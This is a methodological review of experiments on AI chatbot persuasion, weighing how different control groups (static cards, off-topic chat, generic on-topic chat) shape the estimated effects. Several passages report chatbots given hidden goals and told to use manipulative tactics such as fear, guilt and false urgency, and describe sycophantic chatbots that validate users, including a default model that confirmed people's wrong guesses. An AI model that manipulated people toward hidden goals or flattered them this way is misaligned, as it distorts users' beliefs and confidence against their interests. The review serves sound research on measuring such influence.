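*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation. It reports two experiments run in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on how schools should handle controversial topics with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial view. One group read a single generic message, and a second read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to their background. A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons for changing.

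One of the two control groups chatted with GPT-4 about board games for six turns, and the other read a message about board games. Argyle and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and pooled them, so their baseline is half chat and half reading. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but the result is no longer a pure comparison with no AI.

Compared with this baseline, most of the treatments moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but the motivational interview on immigration had no significant effect. The interviews were generally the weakest and least consistent treatment. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments during them, so their weak effects are consistent with the failure of deep canvassing in the British experiments. A chatbot that mostly asks questions and reflects the answers back doesn't persuade people much, even when it is meant to.

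The direct conversation did about as well as the single messages. This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who consider their own result conclusive and note that it differs sharply from Argyle and colleagues' smaller experiments. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could easily have detected an advantage of 2.94 points. However, all their effects were smaller than those Hackenburg and colleagues found. If conversation adds about half as much again to the effect of a message, as it did in Britain, it would add only 1.5 points to a message worth 3, which is right at the limit of what they could detect. Their conversations also lasted only a few minutes at most. The two results may therefore be compatible, and the larger experiments are better evidence that conversation helps.

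### What tailoring adds

Both teams also tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it knows something about the person. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 the participant's answers to questions on topics such as age, religion, income and party, and told it to adapt its message without mentioning them. If the tailored message was more persuasive than the generic one, the difference was too small for the experiments to detect. The chatbots in the conversations also had this background information, so comparing the direct conversation with the tailored message isolates the effect of conversation better than comparing it with the generic one. That comparison shows no clear advantage for conversation either.

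Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring a chatbot's replies to the participant. The simplest was to put the participant's first rating and written explanation into the chatbot's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that included personal details, and trained a separate model to choose the draft reply that would most persuade that person. Across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Chatbots without the personal information moved people by 8.5 points, so tailoring increased persuasion by about 5%. No single method added more than 1 point.

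Most experiments are too small to detect an effect of that size. Detecting 0.43 points would take about 19,000 people in each arm, by the sample-size formula given earlier with a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers. Argyle and colleagues had around 310 per arm, so they would probably have found no difference whether tailoring works about as well as it did in Britain or doesn't work at all.

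These experiments measure only what a profile adds to the tailoring that happens in any conversation. People may reveal enough about themselves in seven turns to make a profile nearly redundant. Other kinds of profile might be more useful. In a 2024 experiment, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI messages fitted to a reader's psychological traits were significantly more persuasive than untailored messages. Studies may disagree partly because they define personalisation differently. For political opinions, though, campaigns have little reason to pay much for personal data, based on the evidence so far.

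### Reading material with the same slant

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group deliberately one-sided material. The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

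About a third of the participants in each subject talked to a chatbot under "explicit steering". It had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a chatbot under "non-explicit steering", which had the same sort of hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this chatbot not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five turns.

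The remaining third turned over cards on a screen. In the policy experiments, all six cards argued for the same side. In finance, three cards praised one investment fund and three criticised the alternative. In health, the cards were focus group reviews, three praising one food supplement and three criticising the other. The funds, supplements and reviews were fictitious.

These cards are a stricter baseline than no persuasive material because they also persuade people. In the British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o moved people about 9 points further than no persuasive material, but only about 3 points further than a static message. Researchers who had used only the message as their control would have reported an effect about a third as large for the same conversations. So a chatbot that does no better than slanted cards may still have changed many minds.

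Better cards make the baseline stricter. Akbulut and colleagues found that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because people trust reviews from others like them more than they trust analysts or search results. The strength of these cards may partly explain why the chatbot looked weakest in health.

### Beliefs and behaviour

Akbulut and colleagues asked people for a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and sorted them by whether they had started on the side the chatbot or cards were promoting. People who started on the other side counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of 50. People who started on the promoted side, or at exactly 50, counted if they moved further in that direction. A move from 49 to 51 can therefore count as persuasion, while a move from 10 to 45 does not. Because Akbulut and colleagues used this measure and did not report an average shift in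 points, their results are hard to compare with those of Hackenburg and colleagues.

Participants then had two chances to act on their final position, one that cost nothing and one that involved money:

- In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition, and they could donate some or all of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group.
- In finance, they first divided an imaginary $1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and they could stake a small real bonus on their chosen split, with a chance of doubling or halving it.
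- In health, they could ask to consult a health adviser, and they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement lasting three to seven days.

The campaign groups did not exist and no investment took place, as the researchers explained afterwards. But people believed they were giving up money when they chose, so their choices are more informative than stated intentions.

The table gives the outcomes for which the three arms differed significantly after correction for the number of tests.

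| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and explicit steering beat non-explicit | Non-explicit steering did worse than the cards |
| Belief flipped | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | Explicit steering beat the cards and non-explicit steering |
| Action at no cost | Both chatbots beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
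| Action involving money | No clear difference | Both chatbots beat the cards | No clear difference |

The chatbots influenced beliefs more consistently than actions. They outperformed the cards in two of the six comparisons involving an action, which were signing petitions and staking a bonus.

Both results could have occurred without the chatbot making people more willing to act. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final position, and the researchers counted signatures that supported the chatbot's goal. If a chatbot persuades more people, more of them will see the petition that supports its goal, and signatures will rise even if each person is just as willing to sign as before. In finance, participants staked their bonus on the split they had chosen. Discussing it may have made them more confident about investing in general, even if they had rejected the chatbot's advice.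 Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped participants engage with the technical details.

The results also differed between countries on all twelve outcomes, mostly because India differed from the other two. Indian participants were more likely to take both kinds of action in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings about manipulation in one country may not apply in another. That is plausible, but these tests pooled the arms within each country, so they compare how often people in each place signed, paid or changed their minds. Those rates may depend on local habits. To show that the chatbot was more effective in India, the researchers would have to compare its advantage over the cards there with its advantage elsewhere.

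### Manipulation or conversation

Comparing the chatbots with the cards can't establish whether manipulation caused the gap between them, because they differ in too many other ways. People who read cards had no one to question, received a fixed amount of information and may have spent less time on the subject. The study included no chatbot that discussed the policy or the fund without a hidden goal. Such a chatbot might also have beaten the cards by explaining things well.

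Comparing explicit with non-explicit steering removes most of these differences, since both groups talked with a chatbot that was trying to influence them. Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet in the policy experiments there was no detectable difference between the two chatbots' effects on what people believed or did.

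Explicit steering had a clear advantage on one belief outcome in finance and one in health, so instructions to manipulate may sometimes help. However, these instructions don't perfectly isolate the effect of manipulative tactics, because the chatbot under non-explicit steering also had instructions not to deceive anyone and still used some of those tactics.

People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because nobody assigned them at random. A chatbot might appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, and then guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct for the number of correlations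 they examined, so some may be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because participants may have responded to ordinary arguments as well as to manipulation. To measure how much the hidden goal contributes, the researchers would need to add a comparison group that has a generic chat about the same fund or policy.

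## Experiments with off-topic chat as the control

The people who read Akbulut and colleagues' cards didn't type anything, wait for replies or have any contact with an AI. Any of these differences might help explain why the chatbots did better. An off-topic chat removes them because both groups spend a similar amount of time typing to a chatbot. Any novelty in chatting with an AI also applies to both groups, and people who dislike it can quit either chat.

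The off-topic group doesn't discuss the topic or hear any facts about it, so the comparison (T − O in the four-arm design) combines the effect of the instruction to persuade with the effect of discussing the topic at all. Off-topic participants are also less likely to guess the study's purpose.

Political scientists use the same design with human persuaders. In *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon recommend a placebo control when possible. They used one in an experiment on door-to-door canvassing.

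### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, made the design familiar in AI research. In the study, which took place in early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it in their own words. The model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

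About 60% of the participants, chosen at random, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue against the theory. It also had each participant's rating and stated reasons, so its messages were tailored to the person as well as targeted at the theory. The other 40% discussed the American medical system, debated whether dogs or cats are better, or talked about their experiences with firefighters. Both groups had three rounds of conversation and knew they were talking to an AI.

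In the first of two studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuasion arm than in the control arm (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. After the first study's conversations, 27.4% of the persuasion arm had dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control arm. The effect was still present when the researchers recontacted the first study's participants two months later.

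Regression to the mean is likely because the studies included only believers, but random assignment came after this selection, so the control arm should regress as much as the treatment arm. Average belief in the control arm fell by only 1% in the first study and 3% in the second.

Regression is easier to see in another part of the first study, where participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the chat. In the control arm, the average rating of theories the participant hadn't chosen to describe rose by 1.64 points, but the average for those the participant had initially believed fell by 3.32 points. In the persuasion arm, ratings of initially believed theories fell by 9.39 points, about 6 points more than in the control arm.

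The off-topic control can't show how much the instruction to persuade mattered, because the control participants also heard none of the chatbot's claims about the theory. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true, and a chatbot not told to persuade would probably have given many of the same facts to anyone who asked about the moon landings. Reflection alone is a less likely explanation for the difference between the groups, because both had written out their reasons for believing the theory beforehand.

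Some evidence also counts against a pure demand effect. About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. People who lowered their ratings just to please the researchers should have lowered these too, but belief in the true conspiracies didn't fall significantly, and the effect was clearly different from the effect on other theories (p = 0.001). Still, fewer than 30 people named a true conspiracy, and the chatbot may have argued less forcefully against conspiracies it had good evidence for.

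### AI against expert persuaders

An off-topic chat can also serve as a common baseline for several kinds of persuader. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of its four experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth measured charitable donations.

In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions and then chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

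The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top 10% of 1,154 workers in a persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

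| Human persuaders | Effect against off-topic chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople (87) | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The two columns add up to an effect of about 13 or 14 points for the AI itself. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It improved their persuasiveness by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead of 4.1 points comes from the coaching experiment alone, and its lead in the debaters' first experiment was 6.0 points.

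The choice of control affects the middle column but not the last one. If the neutral chat moved people 1 point toward the policy position, every effect in the middle column would be 1 point too small. The AI's leads would be unchanged, because the same control is subtracted from both the AI's result and the humans'. The ratios between effects would change, however. The AI looks about 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople (12.9 against 4.7), but with that correction the ratio would be 2.4 (13.9 against 5.7).

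A neutral chat with an AI also resembles the AI arm more than the human arms in the speed and length of replies. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI replied in under a second and averaged 294. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

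Small talk can't explain that 4.2-point drop, because both versions of the AI discussed the same policies with the same aim. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, which fits the earlier British finding that more claims are associated with more persuasion. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood. But the constraint changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

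### Whether small talk is inert

The estimates in both studies are accurate only if the off-topic chat doesn't itself change the opinion being measured. Costello and colleagues found no significant differences between their three control topics and pooled them. But each topic had about 100 people in the first study, so a difference between two topics would have to be about 4 points to reach significance, given the standard deviation of about 15 points implied by the reported effect sizes. An error of that size would matter little for an effect of 16.8 points, but it could hide or double an effect of 4 points. One of the control topics, the medical system, may also have been on-topic for the participants who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

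Porter and Velez compared placebos with no treatment, using reading instead of chat. One of their experiments used a passage against forgiving student debt. The other used a news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally at Ohio State University, which stressed either free speech or public safety. Some participants instead read an unrelated text generated by GPT-2, and others went straight to the question. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

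| Passage | Effect against no text | Effect against placebo text |
|---|---|---|
| Klan rally, free speech | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Klan rally, public safety | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Student debt | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The choice of baseline made no significant difference to the estimates. Porter and Velez point out, however, that the public safety effect was significant when compared with no text but not when compared with the placebo. The effect was weak enough that a shift of 0.03 standard deviations, or less than a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, changed whether it was significant.

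Their proposal to draw placebos from a large pool addresses side effects that vary by topic. Suppose these side effects have a standard deviation of 1 point across topics. A study with a single control topic will typically be off by about 1 point, and recruiting more people won't reduce this error, because everyone in the control group discusses the same topic. If the study draws k topics at random, the typical error falls to 1/√k points, or 0.58 with three topics and 0.2 with 25. Each participant still has only one chat, so the control group doesn't need to be larger.

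Averaging across topics can't remove an effect they all share, such as a better mood after any friendly conversation. The placebos also have to be believable. Participants were less confident that the GPT-2 texts were genuine news than they were about the treatment passages, and people who notice they are reading filler may pay less attention. Current models should be better at producing a convincing chat about an unrelated topic such as gardening.

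### Small talk before persuasion

Small talk might not change a person's opinion but still make them easier to persuade afterwards. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested small talk as an icebreaker on 480 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, with 120 in each of four groups. Everyone had a five-turn conversation with a chatbot that promoted healthier eating. In three of the groups, a second chatbot, Yuu, joined as another target of the persuasion. Yuu raised doubts at first, and in two of these groups it adopted the persuader's view on the third turn.

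The icebreaker was a five-turn chat with Yuu before the persuader arrived. It covered exercise, sleep or cleaning, depending on which habit the participant had rated worst. The table shows each group's attitude change on a five-point scale relative to the group without Yuu, calculated from the differences that Sasaki and Inaba report.

| Yuu's behaviour | Icebreaker | Attitude change relative to persuader alone |
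|---|---|---|
| Comes round | yes | +0.27 (not significant) |
| Comes round | no | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Keeps doubting | yes | −0.36 (significant) |

When Yuu came to agree with the persuader, the icebreaker increased attitude change by 0.425 points (p < 0.01). Yet even the group with the icebreaker did not change their attitudes significantly more than people who had talked only to the persuader. Yuu's early doubts may have weakened the persuasion, and the icebreaker may have offset this.

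The design makes it hard to attribute any effect to small talk in general. The icebreaker doubled the length of the conversation, and its topics included exercise and sleep, which are closely related to healthy eating. People in the icebreaker groups, unlike the others, had also just rated their own exercise, sleep and cleaning habits. Before the chat, every participant practised judging whether a chatbot had been persuaded, so they could easily have guessed what the study was about.

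The outcome measure adds to this problem. The first survey asked, for example, how often people ate three meals a day, and the second asked how often they would like to. Most people want healthier habits than they have, so scores would rise even without persuasion. Random assignment removes that rise from the comparison between groups, but people who have warmed to Yuu may still state more ambitious wishes.

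No group had small talk with the persuader itself, so the experiment can't show whether a chat about cats makes people more receptive when the same chatbot later argues for a higher minimum wage. This wouldn't matter in most persuasion experiments, because the off-topic group never hears the persuasion. It could matter in experiments like Teng and colleagues', where each person had both kinds of chat in random order. If the chats about cats and dogs made people more receptive, the persuasive rounds that followed would look more effective than they would have been on their own.

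### Designing an off-topic chat

The two chats should have the same number of turns and take about the same time. Costello and colleagues set three rounds in both arms, but equal turns don't guarantee equal time. If the persuasive chatbot writes 300 words per reply and the off-topic one writes two sentences, the off-topic chat will end much sooner. Researchers can reduce this gap by setting a reply length in the off-topic chatbot's instructions. They shouldn't discard short conversations afterwards, because people who sit through a long argument are probably more open to it than those who leave early, and excluding the latter would undo the random assignment.

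The control chats should cover different topics for different participants, and none of the topics should be close to the outcome. Hewitt and colleagues kept the topic away from the outcome by using a chat about travel in a study that asked about chatbots. Researchers can also have the control chatbot argue about something unrelated. For example, half the participants could hear the case for a higher minimum wage and the other half the case for a congestion charge, and everyone would answer questions on both. Each group is then the control for the other, and both have had a chatbot argue with them. Participants can still guess which question their chat was meant to affect.

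Testing whether the control chat itself changes the outcome requires a no-AI arm. Researchers can choose the largest acceptable difference between the two arms in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in either direction. This is a better test than looking for a significant difference, because failing to find one isn't enough to show that the chat had no effect. With a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.9 between first and second answers, ruling out a difference of 1 point requires more than 900 people per arm, even if the estimated difference is zero. Researchers who expect a 15-point effect could settle for ruling out a difference of 3 points, which requires about 100 people per arm.

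Researchers should also compare dropout across arms, counting everyone from assignment onward. In the conspiracy studies, 1.8% and 3.7% of participants dropped out, with no sign of a difference between arms. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants in each experiment. In two of those experiments, dropout differed between arms, with fewer people leaving the AI and control chats than the chats with humans.

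They used a method called Lee bounds to check whether this could explain the AI's lead. Suppose 98% of people finish in the AI arm and 96% in the human arm. About 2% of the AI arm's finishers would then have quit if they had faced a human, but nobody knows which ones. Dropping the 2% whose answers ended up most favourable to the persuader gives the lowest plausible effect for the AI, and dropping the least favourable 2% gives the highest. If the top 2% had moved by 60 points in an arm that averaged 13, removing them would lower the average to about 12. In the actual experiments, the AI's lead stayed above zero even at the lower bound.

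Lee bounds assume that switching from one arm to the other changes everyone's chance of quitting in the same direction, if it has any effect. If the persuasive chat drives off 4% who resent the arguments and the chat about beaches drives off 4% who are bored, the dropout rates match and the method removes nobody, even though the remaining groups differ. Comparing the first answers of the people who quit each arm can reveal this problem. If those who quit the persuasive chat started further from the chatbot's position than those who quit the other chat, the estimated treatment effect is probably too large.

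## Experiments with generic chat on the same topic

Comparing targeted persuasion with a generic chat on the same topic separates the effect of the instruction to persuade from the effect of discussing the topic, which an off-topic control can't do. Both groups think about the issue, type about it and read an AI's replies about it. In the four-arm design, this comparison is T − G.

Generic chat on the same topic comes closest of any control to isolating persuasive content, but it is also the hardest to build, because researchers have to decide what a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone should say. Their choice affects the result. Some give the chatbot no instructions, and one told it to reassure people that they were right.

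### Persuading people toward the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, studied whether a chatbot could make Americans' views on the war in Ukraine less extreme. The control group had a generic chat about the war so that both groups would engage equally with the topic.

In December 2024, 811 American adults rated US support for Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level, and Walter screened out anyone who chose it. Participants then talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In the persuasion arm, the chatbot had instructions to move the person to 4 and fact-checked arguments for that position, with one set for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more. In the control arm,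 the chatbot discussed the same subject as a neutral facilitator. Both chatbots knew the person's first answer.

The persuasive chatbot brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the neutral one did (standard error 0.068), and the effect was still significant a month later. Walter describes this as a reduction of about 20 percentage points, but since everyone started between 1 and 3 points from the midpoint, it is easier to understand as a fall of roughly a fifth in the average distance. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed from 1.86 to 1.58 points in the persuasion arm and didn't change in the control arm. Most people in both arms gave the same answer as before, so a minority must have moved fairly far.

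People enjoyed the persuasive chatbot less than the neutral one and trusted it less, so enjoyment and trust don't explain the result. They reported learning more from it, which suggests the arguments mattered. But only the persuasive chatbot had the list of arguments, so the 0.39 points combine the effect of its goal to persuade with the effect of better material. To separate these effects, Walter would have needed a third chatbot with the same list but no goal to persuade.

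The larger problem is that the control chatbot was also given a goal. Its system prompt told it to avoid changing participants' minds and to make them "feel validated in their opinions and leave the conversation with stronger confidence". The experiment therefore compares a chatbot instructed to change opinions with one instructed to preserve them.

This could exaggerate the effect of persuasion in two ways. First, the control chatbot might have pushed people further from the middle, but the evidence is against this, because the gap between liberals and conservatives stayed the same and about as many people moved outward in one arm as in the other. Second, it might have held people in place when an ordinary conversation would have softened their views. The experiment had no uninstructed arm to test this. If an uninstructed chatbot would have brought people 0.1 points closer to the middle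 (an invented figure), the effect of the instruction to persuade would be 0.29 points instead of 0.39.

### A benchmark without a neutral arm

Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, dropped the neutral chatbot. Its 838 participants rated whether the United States should reduce immigration. One group talked to GPT-4o, which again had instructions to move them to the middle of a seven-point scale. Each person in the second group talked to another participant, who had the opposite view and would earn $1 for changing their opinion. The third group read the same list of arguments that the human persuaders had received and the chatbot used.

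Walter reports that all three treatments reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, with no significant differences between them. The comparison between treatments is sound because he assigned people at random. The evidence that each treatment reduced polarisation is weaker because it comes from before-and-after changes within each group. Walter had again screened out everyone who started in the middle, so regression to the mean would also move people toward it. The change in the human-chat group wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.143).

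The human persuaders also moved toward the middle, although nobody had instructions to persuade them. Their average distance from it fell from 1.87 to 1.75 (p = 0.010), and Walter found no significant difference between their movement and that of the people they were trying to persuade. The persuaders had read the arguments and discussed immigration, so engaging with the topic could have moved them. The change could also be regression to the mean. In either case, an appreciable part of the movement in this experiment may have had nothing to do with anyone's attempt to persuade.

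Static text did at least as well as the chatbot here, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation beat a 200-word message by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. One likely reason is that Walter's readers saw all ten arguments, while a typical AI conversation covered four. A list that includes both sides of the immigration debate is also well suited to moving people toward the middle.

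### Flattering, disagreeable and unprompted chatbots

Leaving the control chatbot without instructions avoids Walter's difficulty. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this and also kept an off-topic control. In its first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three of the four groups discussed gun control, each with a different chatbot: an unprompted one, which had no instructions from the researchers; a sycophantic one, instructed to validate the person's view; or a disagreeable one, instructed to question it. The fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs.

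The second experiment repeated this design with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, had no unprompted arm (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control, the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The sycophantic chatbot also made people 4.04 points more certain. The unprompted chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would.

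The effects of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots differ by 4.96 points. An experiment with only those two arms would have found this difference but couldn't have shown whether flattery had hardened opinions or disagreement had softened them. Comparing each arm with the off-topic chat suggests that flattery and disagreement each accounted for about half of the difference.

The split changes if the unprompted chatbot is the reference. An effect that isn't statistically significant may still be a point or two in either direction, which would change both contrasts. The table shows both contrasts for four assumed values of this effect.

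| Assumed effect of unprompted chatbot against off-topic chat | Sycophantic against unprompted | Disagreeable against unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +3.68 | −1.28 |
| 0 | +2.68 | −2.28 |
| +1 | +1.68 | −3.28 |
| +2 | +0.68 | −4.28 |

In the last row, instructing the chatbot to flatter adds almost nothing, because the unprompted chatbot already does most of what a flatterer would do. In the first row, flattery has a much larger effect than disagreement. The pets control would give the same two numbers, +2.68 and −2.28, in every case.

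Iyer takes the result for the unprompted chatbot to mean that it did not behave like a sycophantic one. That is possible, but finding no significant difference between the unprompted chatbot and a chat about pets isn't enough to show it. That would require directly comparing the unprompted and sycophantic chatbots, with a reasonably narrow margin of error.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy changes attitudes. They divided the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or challenged. The sycophantic chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one when both supplied facts, but the two did not differ when neither did. Validation made the chats more enjoyable, but the more extreme attitudes seem to have come from hearing facts on only one side. This fits the large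 British experiments, in which supplying facts was more persuasive than listening attentively.

### Open discussion as the treatment

Hewitt and colleagues used an ordinary conversation about politics as the treatment and compared it with a chat about travel. This comparison measures G − O in the four-arm notation. Their experiment, published in March 2026, included 4,088 American participants, six widely used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 65 policy proposals grouped into twelve topics.

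Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic. Their chatbot's only instruction was to keep its model name and maker secret, so that people's feelings about particular companies wouldn't affect the result. The interface encouraged participants to explore their own views and use the chatbot as a discussion partner. They sent an average of 6.6 messages over ten minutes.

On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on US politics and 1.30 on chatbot policy. These figures ignore direction, so they include small changes that people made for no reason. Views still shifted significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues describe the shifts as modest compared with those in experiments that instruct a model to persuade. This suggests that T − G is well above zero, but the evidence is loose because the experiments used different questions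 and scales.

Hewitt and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this was a desirable kind of influence. They compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Across the proposals, chatbot conversations tended to move average opinion the same way as these polls had (p = 0.02 for US politics and p = 0.01 for chatbot policy). The travel group's changes showed no such association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), which is some evidence that discussing the policies caused it. However, the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and an association would have been harder to detect.

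The travel group also changes the conclusion about polarisation, since a study without it would have reported that ordinary chatbots polarise people. Participants' answers were more spread out after they discussed a policy, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1 points. This rise was statistically significant on its own, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07).

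The control group, which discussed travel, needed to do so with an AI because half of the topics concerned chatbots themselves, such as whether they should be as human-like as possible or be allowed to give answers that some people find offensive. Talking to any chatbot for ten minutes shows people how human it seems, which could change their opinions on these topics. Subtracting the control group's change removes that effect.

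Contact with an AI may not change opinions about AI much. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people had repeated friendly conversations with a chatbot and also wrote in a journal. Their attitudes toward AI chatbots averaged 3.37 in the chat condition and 3.40 in the journal condition, with no detectable difference (p = 0.720). But people can change their opinions on a particular rule while their general attitude stays the same, so Hewitt and colleagues were right to use an AI chat as their control.

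### What a default chatbot already does

Training shapes how a chatbot responds even without a persuasion prompt, and it may make the chatbot tend to agree with people. If so, using that chatbot as the control subtracts the effect of this tendency from the result.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. A common guess is "goes up by two". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. Each of the 557 participants made a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, received another sequence from GPT-5.1 and guessed again, for three rounds. Batista and Griffiths randomly varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

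| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Among people who used a fifth chatbot, which was told to be agreeable but not how to choose sequences, 11.8% found the rule. People who used the default chatbot found it no more often than those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and they also ended up more confident than before.

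The reason confirming examples are so unhelpful is that 8-10-12 fits both "goes up by two" and "all even". Batista and Griffiths show that such examples mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't realise how the chatbot chose them. Let p(h) be the person's belief that rule h is correct, and suppose the person names each rule with a probability equal to that belief. A sycophantic chatbot then picks an example d that the named rule would produce. The overall chance of seeing d is

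p(d) = Σ p(d|h) p(h),

summed over all the rules. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, the person's new belief in h is p(d|h) p(h) / p(d). To find the average new belief, multiply this by the chance of seeing each d and add up the results. The p(d) terms cancel, leaving

p(h) × Σ p(d|h) = p(h),

because the probabilities of all the examples that a rule could produce add up to 1. On average, the new belief equals the old one.

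Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 guess "goes up by two" and 30 guess "all even". The 70 see sequences such as 8-10-12 and become nearly certain that they are right. The other 30 see sequences such as 4-20-6, which rule out "goes up by two", and become certain of "all even". The split is still 70 to 30, so the group has learned nothing, but everyone is more confident.

A researcher who used the default chatbot as the control would conclude that instructing a chatbot to confirm people's guesses makes no difference, since the shares who found the rule were 8.4% and 5.9%. But the default chatbot itself reduced that share by 23.6 percentage points compared with random sequences, so comparing only the two chatbots would leave out this effect.

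The claim that the two chatbots were equivalent is less well supported. Batista and Griffiths counted discovery rates as equivalent if they were within 11.9 percentage points of each other. The default rate was 5.9%, so a chatbot that led three times as many people to the rule would still have counted as equivalent. The data support only the weaker conclusion that the difference is probably not large.

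The experiment also had no group that worked on the puzzle without an AI. Wason found that people on their own mostly test sequences that fit their guess, so such a group might have done as badly as the people with the default chatbot. Random sequences are unusually good evidence for this puzzle. The comparison shows how much more a chatbot could have helped people, but it doesn't show that the default one left them worse off than working alone.

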